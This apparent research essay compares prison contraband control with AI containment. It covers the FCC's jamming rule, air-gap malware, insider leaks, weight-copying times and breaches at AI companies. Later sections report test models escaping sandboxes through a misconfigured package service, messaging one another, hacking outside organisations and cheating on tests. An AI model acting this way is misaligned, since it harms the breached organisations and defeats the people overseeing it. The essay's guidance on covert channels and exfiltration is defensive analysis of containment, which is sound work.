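Some supporters had also argued that Section 333 doesn't protect prisoners' phones, because state law forbids prisoners to have them and so they are not "authorised". The FCC rejected this because it, not a state or a prison, authorises use of the airwaves. Mobile phone users have no radio licence of their own. Their carrier's licence covers them, and under the rules at the time it also covered a prisoner with a smuggled phone.

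In September 2025 the FCC proposed to change that rule. The carrier's licence would no longer cover contraband phones in prisons, so Section 333 would not protect them. Prisons would still need permission to transmit the jamming signal. Ideally they would lease frequencies from the carriers, as they would for managed access, but the proposal included a fallback licence if they could not arrange a lease. The jammers would also need FCC approval as radio equipment, according to an FCC news release (2025).

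Withdrawing legal protection from the phones meant that carriers might break the law each time one connected to their network. *Prison Legal News*, a magazine about prisoners' rights, reported a proposal to shield carriers from liability for these connections unless they failed to negotiate in good faith with a prison that wanted to jam the phones.

The attorneys general of Arkansas and 22 other states wrote in favour of the proposal before the FCC adopted it. Opposition came mainly from the carriers. *Sen. Cotton, Rep. Kustoff Pressure FCC's Carr to Allow Mobile Phone Jamming* (Office of Rep. David Kustoff, 2026) describes intense opposition from AT&T, Verizon and the mobile trade group CTIA, which argued that the FCC lacked the authority to let state prisons jam mobile phones.

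The carriers' legal case is stronger than their commercial interest might suggest. Jamming noise affects contraband phones, which have lost their legal protection, but it also affects an officer's authorised phone in the same corridor and the licensed tower that a contraband phone is trying to reach. The FCC answers that careful engineering can confine the interference to its intended targets, which makes the interpretation of the law depend partly on how well each jammer works.

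The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, also thought jamming violated Section 333. In a letter to the FCC, ITIF (2026) added that jammers may look cheaper than managed access because their price leaves out the calls that law-abiding people nearby lose. A fair comparison would be between managed access and an equally well-targeted jamming system.

Wireless carriers have argued for years that such a system would cost about as much as managed access. CTIA said jamming was "quick and cheap only when done in an unsophisticated, brute force manner". The worked example partly supports them, since installing a jammer beside almost every cell takes far more construction than buying one strong jammer. Still, a remote prison with thick walls may not need that much precision, so the cheap version could be good enough there.

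Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat when it voted on the final rule, supported the goal from the start but doubted the method. Gomez (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, noted that the law expressly prohibits interfering with authorised signals. She also worried about bringing jamming equipment into the American market. A device that can jam phones in a cell block could also jam a burglar alarm, and as prisons buy more jammers, there will be more to steal or resell.

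CTIA made a last attempt to change the rules on 12 November 2026. It said recent testing at a South Carolina prison had shown interference with lawful communications inside and outside the prison, and warned of disruption to 911 calls and emergency alerts (Keith, 2026, *Wireless Industry Seeks Changes to FCC’s Proposed Prison Phone Jamming Rules*).

A week later, on 19 November, the commissioners voted unanimously to let state prisons jam signals from contraband phones (Associated Press, *FCC gives state prisons the go-ahead to jam signals from contraband cellphones*, 2026). *FCC Unanimously Approves Prison Jamming Order* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the order creates a new category of unauthorised signals that includes those from contraband phones. This keeps the central idea of the 2025 proposal. Gomez voted for the order but said it might accidentally disrupt emergency calls or home security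 systems.

According to KFYI's *FCC Approves State Prison Cellphone Jamming To Curb Contraband* (2026), before using a jammer, a state prison department must apply separately for each prison, describe how the system will work and show through testing that it won't disrupt legitimate service outside the grounds. A city jail could find the last condition hard to meet, while a prison surrounded by fields could meet it fairly easily. The condition also gives less protection to people inside the fence, such as an officer in the yard trying to call an ambulance.

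South Carolina will probably be among the first to apply, starting with Broad River Correctional Institution. *FCC move could allow South Carolina prisons to jam illegal cellphones* (Washington, 2026) reported in October that the state was ready to jam signals in prisoners' living quarters as soon as the FCC allowed it. If the carriers go to court, judges will have to decide whether the FCC can remove a phone's protection by redefining what it has authorised. Carr has said he is confident that the courts will back him.

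The vote doesn't help AI companies, because the FCC's proposal would allow jamming only in prisons. A private laboratory that jammed its own building would still risk breaking federal law, so it would have to rely on shielding and detection.

### Ways round the barrier

The most serious side effect of jamming is that it blocks emergency calls, such as one to report a stabbing, along with calls to drug dealers. Officers who rely on mobile phones also lose contact unless the prison gives them radios on other frequencies. Jamming may disrupt those radios too, because police and fire services use frequencies right next to the mobile carriers'. An association of public safety agencies told the FCC that jammers would need extremely narrow filters to avoid the public safety frequencies, and that each one should be tested.

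Prisoners can benefit from the same gaps between frequencies. A jammer or managed access system has to cover every band a phone might use, and carriers keep adding new ones. A system that covers nine bands out of ten may stop nearly all the phones in a prison when it is first installed. But prisoners will soon learn which models and carriers still work, and smugglers will bring in those phones.

A phone that a mobile carrier has disabled can generally still use Wi-Fi, so a prisoner within range of an office network needs only the password, which an officer could write on a scrap of paper. A prison could jam Wi-Fi too, but that would also disconnect its own wireless cameras, tablets and computers in the area. In its 2025 proposal, the FCC asked whether to allow jamming on satellite frequencies and on the unlicensed frequencies that Wi-Fi uses.

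Satellites are a growing problem because some ordinary phones can now send messages through them. The signal comes from above, so a new tower or the prison's location makes little difference, though the phone usually needs a fairly clear view of the sky. Interfering with commercial satellite transmissions can also be a federal crime under a separate law. The FCC noted that law but has no power to change it. A prisoner in an exercise yard might therefore be able to send a message that the prison has neither the equipment nor the legal right to block.

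Some alternatives would avoid transmitting noise. Carriers could refuse service to any phone that their networks locate inside a prison, or phone makers could build handsets that shut down when they detect a special beacon. The FCC has asked about both for years. Refusing service requires locating phones precisely enough that one across the street keeps working. The beacon system requires manufacturers to add the feature to every phone and prevent users from removing it. Old phones without the feature would still work, so prisoners would have good reason to buy them.

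All of these systems need upkeep because walls change, antennas fail, and phone carriers move or strengthen their towers. The FCC warned prisons that costs can rise with the engineering and maintenance needed to confine interference to contraband phones. This is a problem for departments that struggle to keep officers at the front gate, since a neglected jammer may run for months without blocking much.

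The people who run the equipment are also insiders. In a managed access system, a technician who adds one phone to the list gives its owner a permanent connection, and the entry looks much like one for a new nurse. A gang might pay well for that, because one change to the list could be worth more than dozens of deliveries. Someone who approves requests to disable phones could leave out a favoured prisoner's phone. Changes to a list leave a record that another employee can check, unlike a phone handed over in a corridor, but the record helps little unless someone compares the list with the staff who are supposed to be on it.

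Unlike a managed access system, a jammer has no list of approved phones to corrupt, but staff can turn it off. An officer might do so for a bribe, to call for help when a colleague is injured, or to use their own phone on a long night shift. Similarly, an engineer at an AI laboratory can defeat a room's shielding by propping the door open to take a call.

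## How people carry data and malware across air gaps

Shielding keeps radio signals out of a room, but staff still have to carry updates, results and repair laptops in and out, and this traffic can be heavy. SIPRNet, the US military's network for information classified up to secret, is almost entirely separate from the public internet. Pentagon officials Takai and Ferguson (2011) told the Senate in *Joint Statement for the Record* that it linked about 2,000 sites and had at least 400,000 users. They said that people had to move data from it to allies' networks and to weapons, and that units in the field relied too heavily on removable media such as discs and drives.

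### USB drives in the known attacks

The security company ESET (2021) reviewed all publicly known malware built for air-gapped networks. It counted 17 sets of tools, made over about 15 years, mostly or entirely for spying. All 17 used USB drives to move data across the gap.

Most of the attackers didn't need an accomplice. They first infected an internet-connected computer, often through an email attachment. When somebody plugged a USB drive into that computer, the malware copied itself onto the drive. An employee who didn't know about the malware then took the drive to an isolated computer, where the malware collected files and hid them on the drive. The next time the employee used the drive on the connected computer, the malware sent the files to the attackers.

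Rarer attacks used no internet-connected computer. In those cases, ESET found signs of a helper on site, who would have had to prepare the drive, run the malware and take the stolen files away. About half of all 17 malware frameworks could only send data out. The others could also bring commands in, but each exchange had to wait for someone to carry the drive across again. An isolated AI that relied on an unwitting carrier would face the same delay.

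ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes a hacking group with tools for reaching air-gapped computers. The group targeted a South Asian embassy in Belarus, starting in August 2019 or earlier, and a government organisation in a European Union country from May 2022 to March 2024.

These are only the attacks that somebody detected. Security companies find much of their malware through reports that customers' computers send back, and isolated computers send none. Several of the 17 had operated for years before anyone exposed them, and three are known only from leaked documents. The sample probably also favours USB drives, because an attack that passes through a connected computer leaves traces where antivirus software can find them. ESET counted only malware, so its total excludes employees who copied files and walked out. The review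 is good evidence that USB drives can carry attacks across air gaps, but it can't show what share of all breaches involved them.

### Stuxnet at Natanz

Stuxnet is malware that sabotaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. It became publicly known in 2010, and most observers attribute it to the United States and Israel. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017), a technical reconstruction, describes two versions. The earlier one closed valves to raise the pressure inside the centrifuges. The 2009 version changed their speed, for instance from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes.

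Somebody had to bring the early version in, most likely on an engineer's laptop or in an infected file on a USB stick. Many industrial controllers have no network connection, which protects them from the internet but means engineers have to connect a laptop to them in person.

The later version could copy itself between computers and onto USB sticks. Langner suggests that the attackers may have lost access to the authorised staff whose computers they had been infecting directly. If so, they went from using a few chosen carriers to relying on anyone who happened to bring a drive. According to Business Insider, one of the planners said there was "always an idiot around" who didn't think about the thumb drive in their hand. But the attackers lost their secrecy, because the new version was much easier to recognise as malware and spread far beyond Iran.

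Each copy of Stuxnet kept a log of the computers it had passed through, which let researchers trace it back. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) identified five Iranian companies where the 2009 and 2010 versions started. Four built industrial control systems, and the fifth was probably the main manufacturer of Iran's centrifuges. One company was infected only hours after the attackers finished the file, which almost rules out a USB drive as the source of that infection. The attackers could apparently reach the contractors remotely and needed a person only to carry the malware from there across the air gap.

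*More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes Langner's explanation that contractors were easier targets than the plant. However good the plant's firewalls were, contractors were allowed to bring their devices inside and connect them. In Langner's account, the contractors did not know they were carrying the malware. It is unclear what rules Natanz had for their devices.

In January 2024, the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant gave a different account of the early attack. SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware Into Iranian* summarises it. Dutch intelligence allegedly recruited Erik van Sabben, a 36-year-old engineer, in 2005. He worked for a transport company in Dubai, did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife. One of the newspaper's sources said that he installed a water pump containing the malware at Natanz.

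There are good reasons to doubt the details. Langner responded that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet", and earlier reports had described an Iranian engineer and a USB drive. Van Sabben can't give his own account because he died in a motorcycle accident about two weeks after the attack.

Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation* describes a debate that followed the story, over how much the Dutch services had known and whether they had properly informed ministers or parliament. According to Cyber Daily's *Dutch engineer revealed as Stuxnet agent* (2024), the newspaper found that neither van Sabben nor the Dutch service knew the specifics of the operation. If that is right, he knew he was working for an intelligence service but not what he was delivering. A recruiter can describe a serious task as a minor one to get a carrier to agree to it.

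### The US military infection of 2008

In autumn 2008, malware called agent.btz spread through US military networks, including classified ones. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, wrote that it started when someone plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East (reported in Shachtman 2010, *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*). Lynn later said the person was moving data from the unclassified network to the classified one, according to CHDS, a US homeland security centre. General Keith Alexander told Congress that the personnel involved "had no idea" they were planting malware (quoted in ShoutWiki, *2008 cyberattack on the United States*).

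The main protection was the separation between the networks, and Lynn said officials had not believed anyone could get into the classified network. The Pentagon banned thumb drives only in November 2008, after the infection. Many officers in the field objected because they used the drives to download combat images and share reports, according to a Washington Post account quoted in emptywheel's *Operation Buckshot Yankee and WikiLeaks* (2011), a post on a national security blog. The Pentagon relaxed the ban in February 2010.

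Analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) discovered the infection when the malware tried to contact its creator from inside the classified network, according to *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response — and debate over dealing with threats* (Nakashima, 2011). The malware may never have received a reply, because the network had few links to the internet, and it is unclear whether any secrets got out. Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency, but some officers who fought the infection doubted this, partly because the malware was simple. A security company had rated an earlier version "very low" risk.

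The malware's simplicity makes the case more worrying for containment, because the military needed nearly 14 months to clean out even a weak program. The general in charge of defending the networks asked how many computers were on them and couldn't get an answer for more than a month.

### Drives left on a campus

The person who brought in agent.btz was presumably using the drive for work. In *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find*, Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues tested whether people would also use a drive they had found. In April 2015 the researchers left 297 drives in car parks, corridors, classrooms and other places at the University of Illinois. When someone opened a file on one of the drives, it contacted the researchers' server.

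People took 290 of the drives (98%) and opened files on 135 (45%). Half of those 135 were in use within seven hours, and the first within six minutes. Most of those who answered a survey said they wanted to find the owner. People opened files on fewer of the drives with a return address than of the unlabelled ones (29% against 45%), as one would expect if finders wanted to help, though a gap that size could be chance. Some finders were also curious. When a drive held both the owner's CV and holiday photos, nearly half opened the photos first.

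The true share of drives that people plugged in is between 45% and 98%, because the researchers could not detect people who plugged in a drive without opening a file or who used a computer with no internet connection. Students and university staff are also under much less pressure to be careful than people who work on a classified network. But an attacker can leave many drives. If trained staff were one-twentieth as likely to plug in a drive as the 45% figure implies, the chance for each drive would be about 2.3%, and the chance that somebody plugs in at least one of ten would be 1 − 0.977¹⁰, or about 20%. Most finders would probably use an ordinary office or home computer, but malware could stay on that computer until someone connected a work drive, as it did in most of the attacks that ESET reviewed.

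### Manning and Snowden

In 2009 and 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, deliberately copied files from SIPRNet onto CDs, took the CDs to her living quarters and sent many of the files to WikiLeaks, a website that published secret documents. She downloaded about 250,000 diplomatic cables, according to the appeal court's opinion in *United States v. Manning*, available on FindLaw. She had a security clearance, had signed two nondisclosure agreements and had promised to use the network only for authorised purposes. She had also made a slide show about protecting sensitive information.

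None of these promises physically stopped her from copying a file. *Witness*, by O'Brien, includes notes of testimony by Captain Thomas Cherepko, who was responsible for the security of the brigade's network. He said soldiers needed to burn CDs for their work, and another officer explained that this was how they shared information with Iraqi forces. Nothing technical prevented anyone from burning classified files, and the "only prevention was trust". Soldiers also kept music and films on the classified network, against the rules. Cherepko deleted them, but they kept reappearing, and nobody was punished. Her discs didn't stand out because so many others were going in and out.

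Manning made her first copies while the Pentagon's ban on thumb drives was in force. The ban was a response to malware coming in on drives, and her brigade still had another way to take files out. No search or software caught her. She told a hacker in an online chat what she had done, and he reported her.

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, also acted deliberately when he took classified documents from the agency's site in Hawaii. Officials said he used a thumb drive even though the agency barred such devices, according to a news report quoted in emptywheel's *DOD, in 2015, after Next Big Leak* (2013). The report doesn't explain why the ban failed. He may have had an exemption, which systems administrators like him often need, or perhaps nobody searched him. Investigators could tell how many documents he had downloaded and from which server, so the agency had records of his activity, but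 those records didn't stop him in time.

Files got out of both Manning's workplace, which allowed discs, and Snowden's, which banned drives. But these cases are famous because the carriers succeeded, and nobody has counted the people a ban discouraged.

### Closing the routes

A one-way link, or data diode, lets staff send data in one direction without carrying a drive. In a common design, a transmitter on one side sends light down a fibre to a receiver on the other. The receiving side has no transmitter, so no software there can send anything back. The sender gets no confirmation that a file arrived intact, so it has to include spare data for repairing errors.

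An AI company could use an inward-only link to deliver updates without giving the weights a way out, although an update could still contain malware. But people also want the system's answers, and adding an outward link for those creates a two-way connection. Its safety depends on how well people or software check what passes through. A contractor's laptop can also bypass both links, as Langner thinks happened at Natanz.

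Sealing or disabling ports makes drives harder to use. After the WikiLeaks disclosures, the Pentagon stopped SIPRNet computers from writing to removable media, except for about 12% that needed to for operational reasons. Software reported every write on those machines as it happened, and some were shared terminals that took two people to operate. DCSA's *DSS CTO 10 133 Guidance Checklist*, from a US defence security agency, makes "no writing" the default. But exceptions remain. A checklist from STIG Viewer (2026) still requires each site to list the people who may transfer data from SIPRNet.

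Blocking writes keeps files from leaving on a drive, but the drive can still bring in malware unless the computer also blocks reads. A computer that blocks all storage devices may still accept a keyboard, and Tischer and colleagues note earlier research in which a USB drive was reprogrammed to act as one.

Staff can also check each drive on a separate computer before using it. This should work fairly well against familiar methods. More than three-quarters of the tools ESET reviewed relied on malicious shortcut files or on a Windows feature that ran programs automatically, and Microsoft has since fixed many of the flaws involved. A check is much less likely to catch the first use of a new flaw. Isolated computers also tend to get fixes late, because somebody has to carry those in too.

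Shielded rooms protect against leaks by radio, and other insulation can reduce leaks by sound or light. Researchers have demonstrated many such leaks in laboratories, but ESET found no confirmed case in a real attack and advised defenders to deal with USB drives first. That advice is sensible for an ordinary isolated network, but an AI company has more reason to worry because a capable AI might find such a channel without anyone planting malware. Even so, a slow channel is far more useful for sending messages than for sending weights. At 1,000 bits per second, a 100-character message takes less than a second, while the 810 gigabytes of the largest Llama 3.1 model would take about 205 years.

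Banning devices at the door would stop an engineer from absent-mindedly charging a phone from a contained computer. The ban would stop someone like Snowden only if searches found what he was carrying, and searches can easily miss a memory card. Repairs also create exceptions to the ban. A company could reduce these by keeping its own repair laptops permanently inside, but staff would then have to bring in updates for those laptops.

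### How long it takes to copy the weights

Stolen data can be easier to hide than a smuggled phone, which is at least a few centimetres long, because the thief has to hide only the storage device, and storage keeps getting smaller. If a diplomatic cable averages 1,000 words, or about 6 kilobytes, Manning's 250,000 cables came to about 1.5 gigabytes, enough to fill three CDs. The Llama weights are 540 times larger and would need nearly 1,200 CDs, but they fit on one modern portable drive.

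The time to copy the weights is their size divided by the drive's speed. At 100 megabytes per second, 810,000 megabytes take 8,100 seconds, or two and a quarter hours. The table gives times for three typical speeds. The smallest file is the same model with each weight rounded to half a byte, which reduces quality somewhat, and the largest is a hypothetical model with two trillion weights at two bytes each.

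| Size of the weights | Slow USB stick (30 MB/s) | Portable hard disk (100 MB/s) | Fast portable drive (1,000 MB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 203 GB | 1 h 53 min | 34 min | 3 min |
| 810 GB | 7 h 30 min | 2 h 15 min | 14 min |
| 4,000 GB | 37 h | 11 h | 1 h 7 min |

These times assume that the thief can read the whole file and that the computer can supply it as fast as the drive can store it. In practice, the weights may be encrypted or spread over many machines. Copying them is also more conspicuous than copying a document, since few people have a reason to write 810 gigabytes to a portable drive. Software like the Pentagon's could raise an alarm at once, but someone would have to respond within 14 minutes if the thief had a fast drive. If the company capped all exports at 1 megabyte per second, copying the weights would take more than nine days, and researchers who needed only text and charts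 would hardly notice the limit.

The company could also make its computers accept only its own drives and keep those drives small. With 64-gigabyte drives, a thief who had to carry each load out separately would need 13 trips. If each trip carried the same 5% risk of being caught as in the earlier prison example, the company would have about a 49% chance of catching the thief, compared with 5% if the thief could use a single large drive.

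## Breaches at AI companies: insiders, suppliers and faulty isolation

AI companies have had several publicly known breaches since 2022, most of which didn't involve anyone carrying anything past physical security. Some employees sent files out over the network, and some outsiders broke in over the internet. In the summer of 2026, AI models escaped from several test environments because people had built or configured the isolation badly.

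A carrier takes something across a boundary that otherwise works, whereas someone who misconfigures a boundary leaves a gap that an AI can find and use without a helper. An engineer with a drive can remove only one drive's worth of data per trip, but a test computer connected to the internet by mistake stays connected for every test until somebody notices. A company can search and vet its staff to stop carriers, but it has to test the isolation to find a bad connection. A developer who plugs in a wireless adapter is both a carrier and the source of a gap.

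### Employees accused of taking secrets

Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who worked on the software that runs the company's AI data centres, was allowed to see the files he stole. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account, according to the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024). The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* puts the theft at more than 2,000 pages and doesn't mention model weights.

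Google had guards, cameras, badge readers and software that logged file transfers, but it missed a year of uploads by Ding. It noticed when he uploaded more files in December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he wanted those files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave Google. He did not mention the 500 files he had uploaded earlier, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the December files.

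Google found those uploads only after 29 December, when it learned that Ding had presented himself as the head of a Chinese start-up at an investor conference in Beijing. It then searched his network history. By then, more than 19 months had passed since the first upload, and Ding had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing.

Footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days in December when Ding was in China, according to the indictment as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*. The colleague said Ding had asked for this so that he would seem to be at work. The request resembles the small favours that prisoners ask of officers, though nothing suggests that the colleague knew about the theft.

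In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

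The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If a disorganised thief could go undetected for 19 months, a careful one could presumably go undetected for at least as long. Ding also seems to have wanted to run his own company, a motive that a high salary does little to remove. But he had a network connection to use, whereas on an air-gapped network he would have had to carry the files out, and nobody knows whether he would have tried.

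xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says it noticed a theft much sooner. In August 2025 it sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok chatbot in July, before a planned move to OpenAI. By the company's account, it found the copying in a routine review of security logs and he admitted taking files at a meeting in August. This would mean that xAI took weeks to notice, while Google took more than a year and a half. Even so, the engineer already had the files by then.

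Of these cases, an alleged bugging at OpenAI most resembles a phone smuggled into a prison. Prosecutors say Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at the company, hid a thumb-sized circuit board and microphone behind a television in an executive conference room around 28 September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news report. He has pleaded not guilty to one charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison.

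OpenAI's security team found the device on 30 September, during a sweep of the room. According to the FBI's account in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026), a camera filmed Alfozan checking behind the television on 5 October, and he left a bag containing a similar device in another room at about that time. The FBI arrested him and OpenAI fired him on 9 October. Forlini called Alfozan's return to the room a continued breakdown in security, but it may also have helped investigators, since OpenAI was coordinating the timing of his dismissal with the FBI.

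The purpose of the recordings is unclear. OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. In November a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. His lawyer said in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that their investigation wasn't necessarily complete.

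If the allegations are true, an employee brought a forbidden device into the building and any entrance checks failed to stop it. The sweep found the bug because a bug has to stay in the room to be useful, and this one was still there about two days after it was allegedly hidden. An employee could carry out a drive containing model weights in a pocket minutes after copying them, and a sweep the next morning would find nothing.

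### Outsiders and suppliers

Some thieves have broken in without an employee's help. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about its technology from staff discussions, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times story carried by The Star. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its AI.

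Attackers can also try to use staff who don't know they are helping. In 2024 a group that OpenAI suspected was based in China posed as a ChatGPT user and emailed malicious attachments to OpenAI employees (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI said its security controls stopped the emails from reaching the employees' corporate accounts. An employee who opened an attachment would have played the same part as the person who plugged in the agent.btz drive, but without having to physically carry anything in.

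A company also depends on software and services that others run. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up, said its AI agents had used third-party software to enter Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours and had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights, source code or conversations, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its bug bounty, a scheme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

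Cathedral had a reason to make the breach sound serious, since security start-ups benefit from alarming demonstrations, and Anthropic had one to play it down. In both accounts, nobody carried anything in. Still, a breach of business systems could help someone find a carrier later. A thief with salary records and internal messages might learn in an afternoon which employees are short of money or unhappy at work, something prisoners spend weeks learning about officers.

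### Models that got out of tests

In mid-2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, with reduced safeguards to see their full ability. The models worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet. But the sandboxes could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service was connected to the internet. The models exploited flaws in the service to get online and leave messages for one another. In July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

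OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models were mainly trying to cheat by finding answers to test questions, some of which may have had no solution. They obtained limited private data and some of Hugging Face's credentials. Nobody at OpenAI told them to do this or carried anything for them.

People did miss several chances to stop it:

- In late May an internal team saw a model leaving messages and using the internet when it wasn't allowed to.
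- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
- On 5 July, after the package service had failed, OpenAI opened a security incident. The leaders handling it didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. They had the service repaired and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the models were online again.
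- On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder had got in. OpenAI connected this with its own tests on 20 July, after another alert the day before.

OpenAI took 54 days from the first unintended connection, on 26 May, to start shutting the tests down. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) blames significant gaps in monitoring and governance. That seems fair, because the alert on 27 June went to people who could have stopped the test then but did not. Better isolation would therefore have been only part of the remedy.

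A real air gap would have cut the package service off from the internet. Researchers would still have needed the packages, so somebody would have had to bring them in by hand or through a one-way link. A company that fixes this kind of flaw may therefore end up with more carriers than before.

The testing firm Irregular told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but it had misconfigured the test environment, so they could get online without a sophisticated escape. The made-up target of one exercise also shared its name with a real website. According to OpenAI's (2026) statement on tests by outside firms, a model broke into the real site, apparently thinking it was part of the exercise. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the matching name to "human oversight", meaning that its staff had overlooked something, not that a supervisor had failed to watch the model.

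This was a supplier's failure as well as faulty isolation. A supplier can repeat the same mistake for every laboratory that hires it, whereas a corrupt officer usually affects one prison. Incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reportedly involved the same testing vendor (Ofonagoro, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). It later scanned about 481 million transcripts and identified four tests in which its models had reached the open internet. One outside partner had built all four, according to Stan (*Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, 2026).

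AISI, the British institute, deliberately gave the models internet access so that they could find their own tools, as a human attacker would, but wanted them to attack only a simulated network. The instructions named some systems as out of bounds but didn't say how the models were allowed to use the internet. AISI counted 19 events in which models went too far, two of them involving an OpenAI model. It noticed the activity three days after the test began, when its monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and contained it within about an hour. The connection wasn't strictly misconfigured, but the staff had relied on the models to respect limits that nobody had fully spelled out.

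By late August, laboratories and security firms were reconsidering how to run cyber tests, according to Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). Babcock and colleagues had warned ten years earlier that developers might add connections to an isolated system.

### Were carriers the weak point?

The cases can be sorted by whether a thorough search of everyone at the door could have prevented them. The table leaves out the 2024 emails, which OpenAI blocked.

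| Case | What happened | Could a search at the door have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | An employee uploaded files | No |
| xAI, 2025 (alleged) | An employee copied files before leaving | Probably not |
| OpenAI conference room, 2026 (alleged) | An employee hid a microphone | Yes, if it found the device |
| OpenAI messages, 2023 | A hacker broke in from outside | No |
| Anthropic business systems, 2026 | Outside researchers got in through third-party software | No |
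| Hugging Face, 2026 | Models got online through an internal service | No |
| Irregular's tests, 2026 | Staff misconfigured the isolation | No |
| AISI's tests, 2026 | Staff allowed internet access with unclear limits | No |

Only the conference room case clearly involves a carrier at a physical boundary, and a court has not yet decided whether the accused did it. The Google and xAI cases support the broader claim that insiders are dangerous because they already have access. The other five cases are evidence against the idea that carriers are the weakest point at today's AI companies. In the three testing cases, the AI got out without recruiting anyone.

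However, these companies were not running the kind of facility that a strict containment plan describes. Ding's laptop and OpenAI's package service were both connected to networks. People rarely smuggle something past a guard when they can send it over the internet, and an AI trying to escape would presumably also use the internet if it could.

Suppose a company has ten breaches in some period, eight over networks and two by carriers. If it then improves its isolation enough to prevent nine-tenths of the network breaches, it can expect 0.8 network breaches and still two by carriers. The carriers' share rises from 20% to about 71%, even though nobody is smuggling more than before. If thieves who can no longer use the network start carrying drives, the number of carriers will rise too. The cases from 2026 are therefore good evidence about what AI companies need to fix now, but much weaker evidence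 about which route would remain after the fixes.

The prison evidence has the opposite limitation. Prisoners can't escape through a badly configured computer network, so the evidence covers carriers at a mostly physical boundary. An AI company has to guard against both carriers and network faults, and the people best able to prevent one kind of breach may be poorly placed to prevent the other. For example, a gate officer who can find a memory card in somebody's shoe won't spot a faulty network setting.

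### Breaches that nobody has reported

Some outsiders think laboratory security is worse than the known cases suggest. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI claimed that leading American laboratories were poorly protected against theft by other states. A former OpenAI researcher cited in TIME's article on the report described two flaws that could have let attackers steal model weights. OpenAI allegedly left one unfixed for months after staff raised it internally. The company replied that the claims appeared outdated and did not reflect its current security.

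Outsiders can't easily check claims from unnamed sources, and an unfixed flaw doesn't show that anyone exploited it. If the researcher was right, people had again left a gap in the boundary that could be crossed without a human carrier.

Companies have sometimes kept quiet about breaches they knew of. The press revealed the 2023 theft from OpenAI's messages more than a year after it happened. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in 2026 that a group of its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, but only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees said executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied only that its lawyers had done so.

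OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts on both 27 June and 19 July, so The Next Web went too far in arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic had found their models' escapes through manual audits and outside researchers, "not once by automated detection". But Anthropic did find its cases by going back through old records, which suggests there may be others at companies that haven't checked theirs.

A test leaves a transcript, so a company that learns about a new kind of escape can search hundreds of millions of transcripts for it months later. It has no comparable record of what its employees carried out of the building. Camera footage and door logs show who came and went, and a computer may log a large copy to a drive, but these records are little help in detecting a photograph of a screen or a memorised design. Companies are therefore likely to undercount breaches by human carriers more than breaches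 from misconfigured tests, and we can't infer from the five-to-three split between the cases in the table how often each kind happens.

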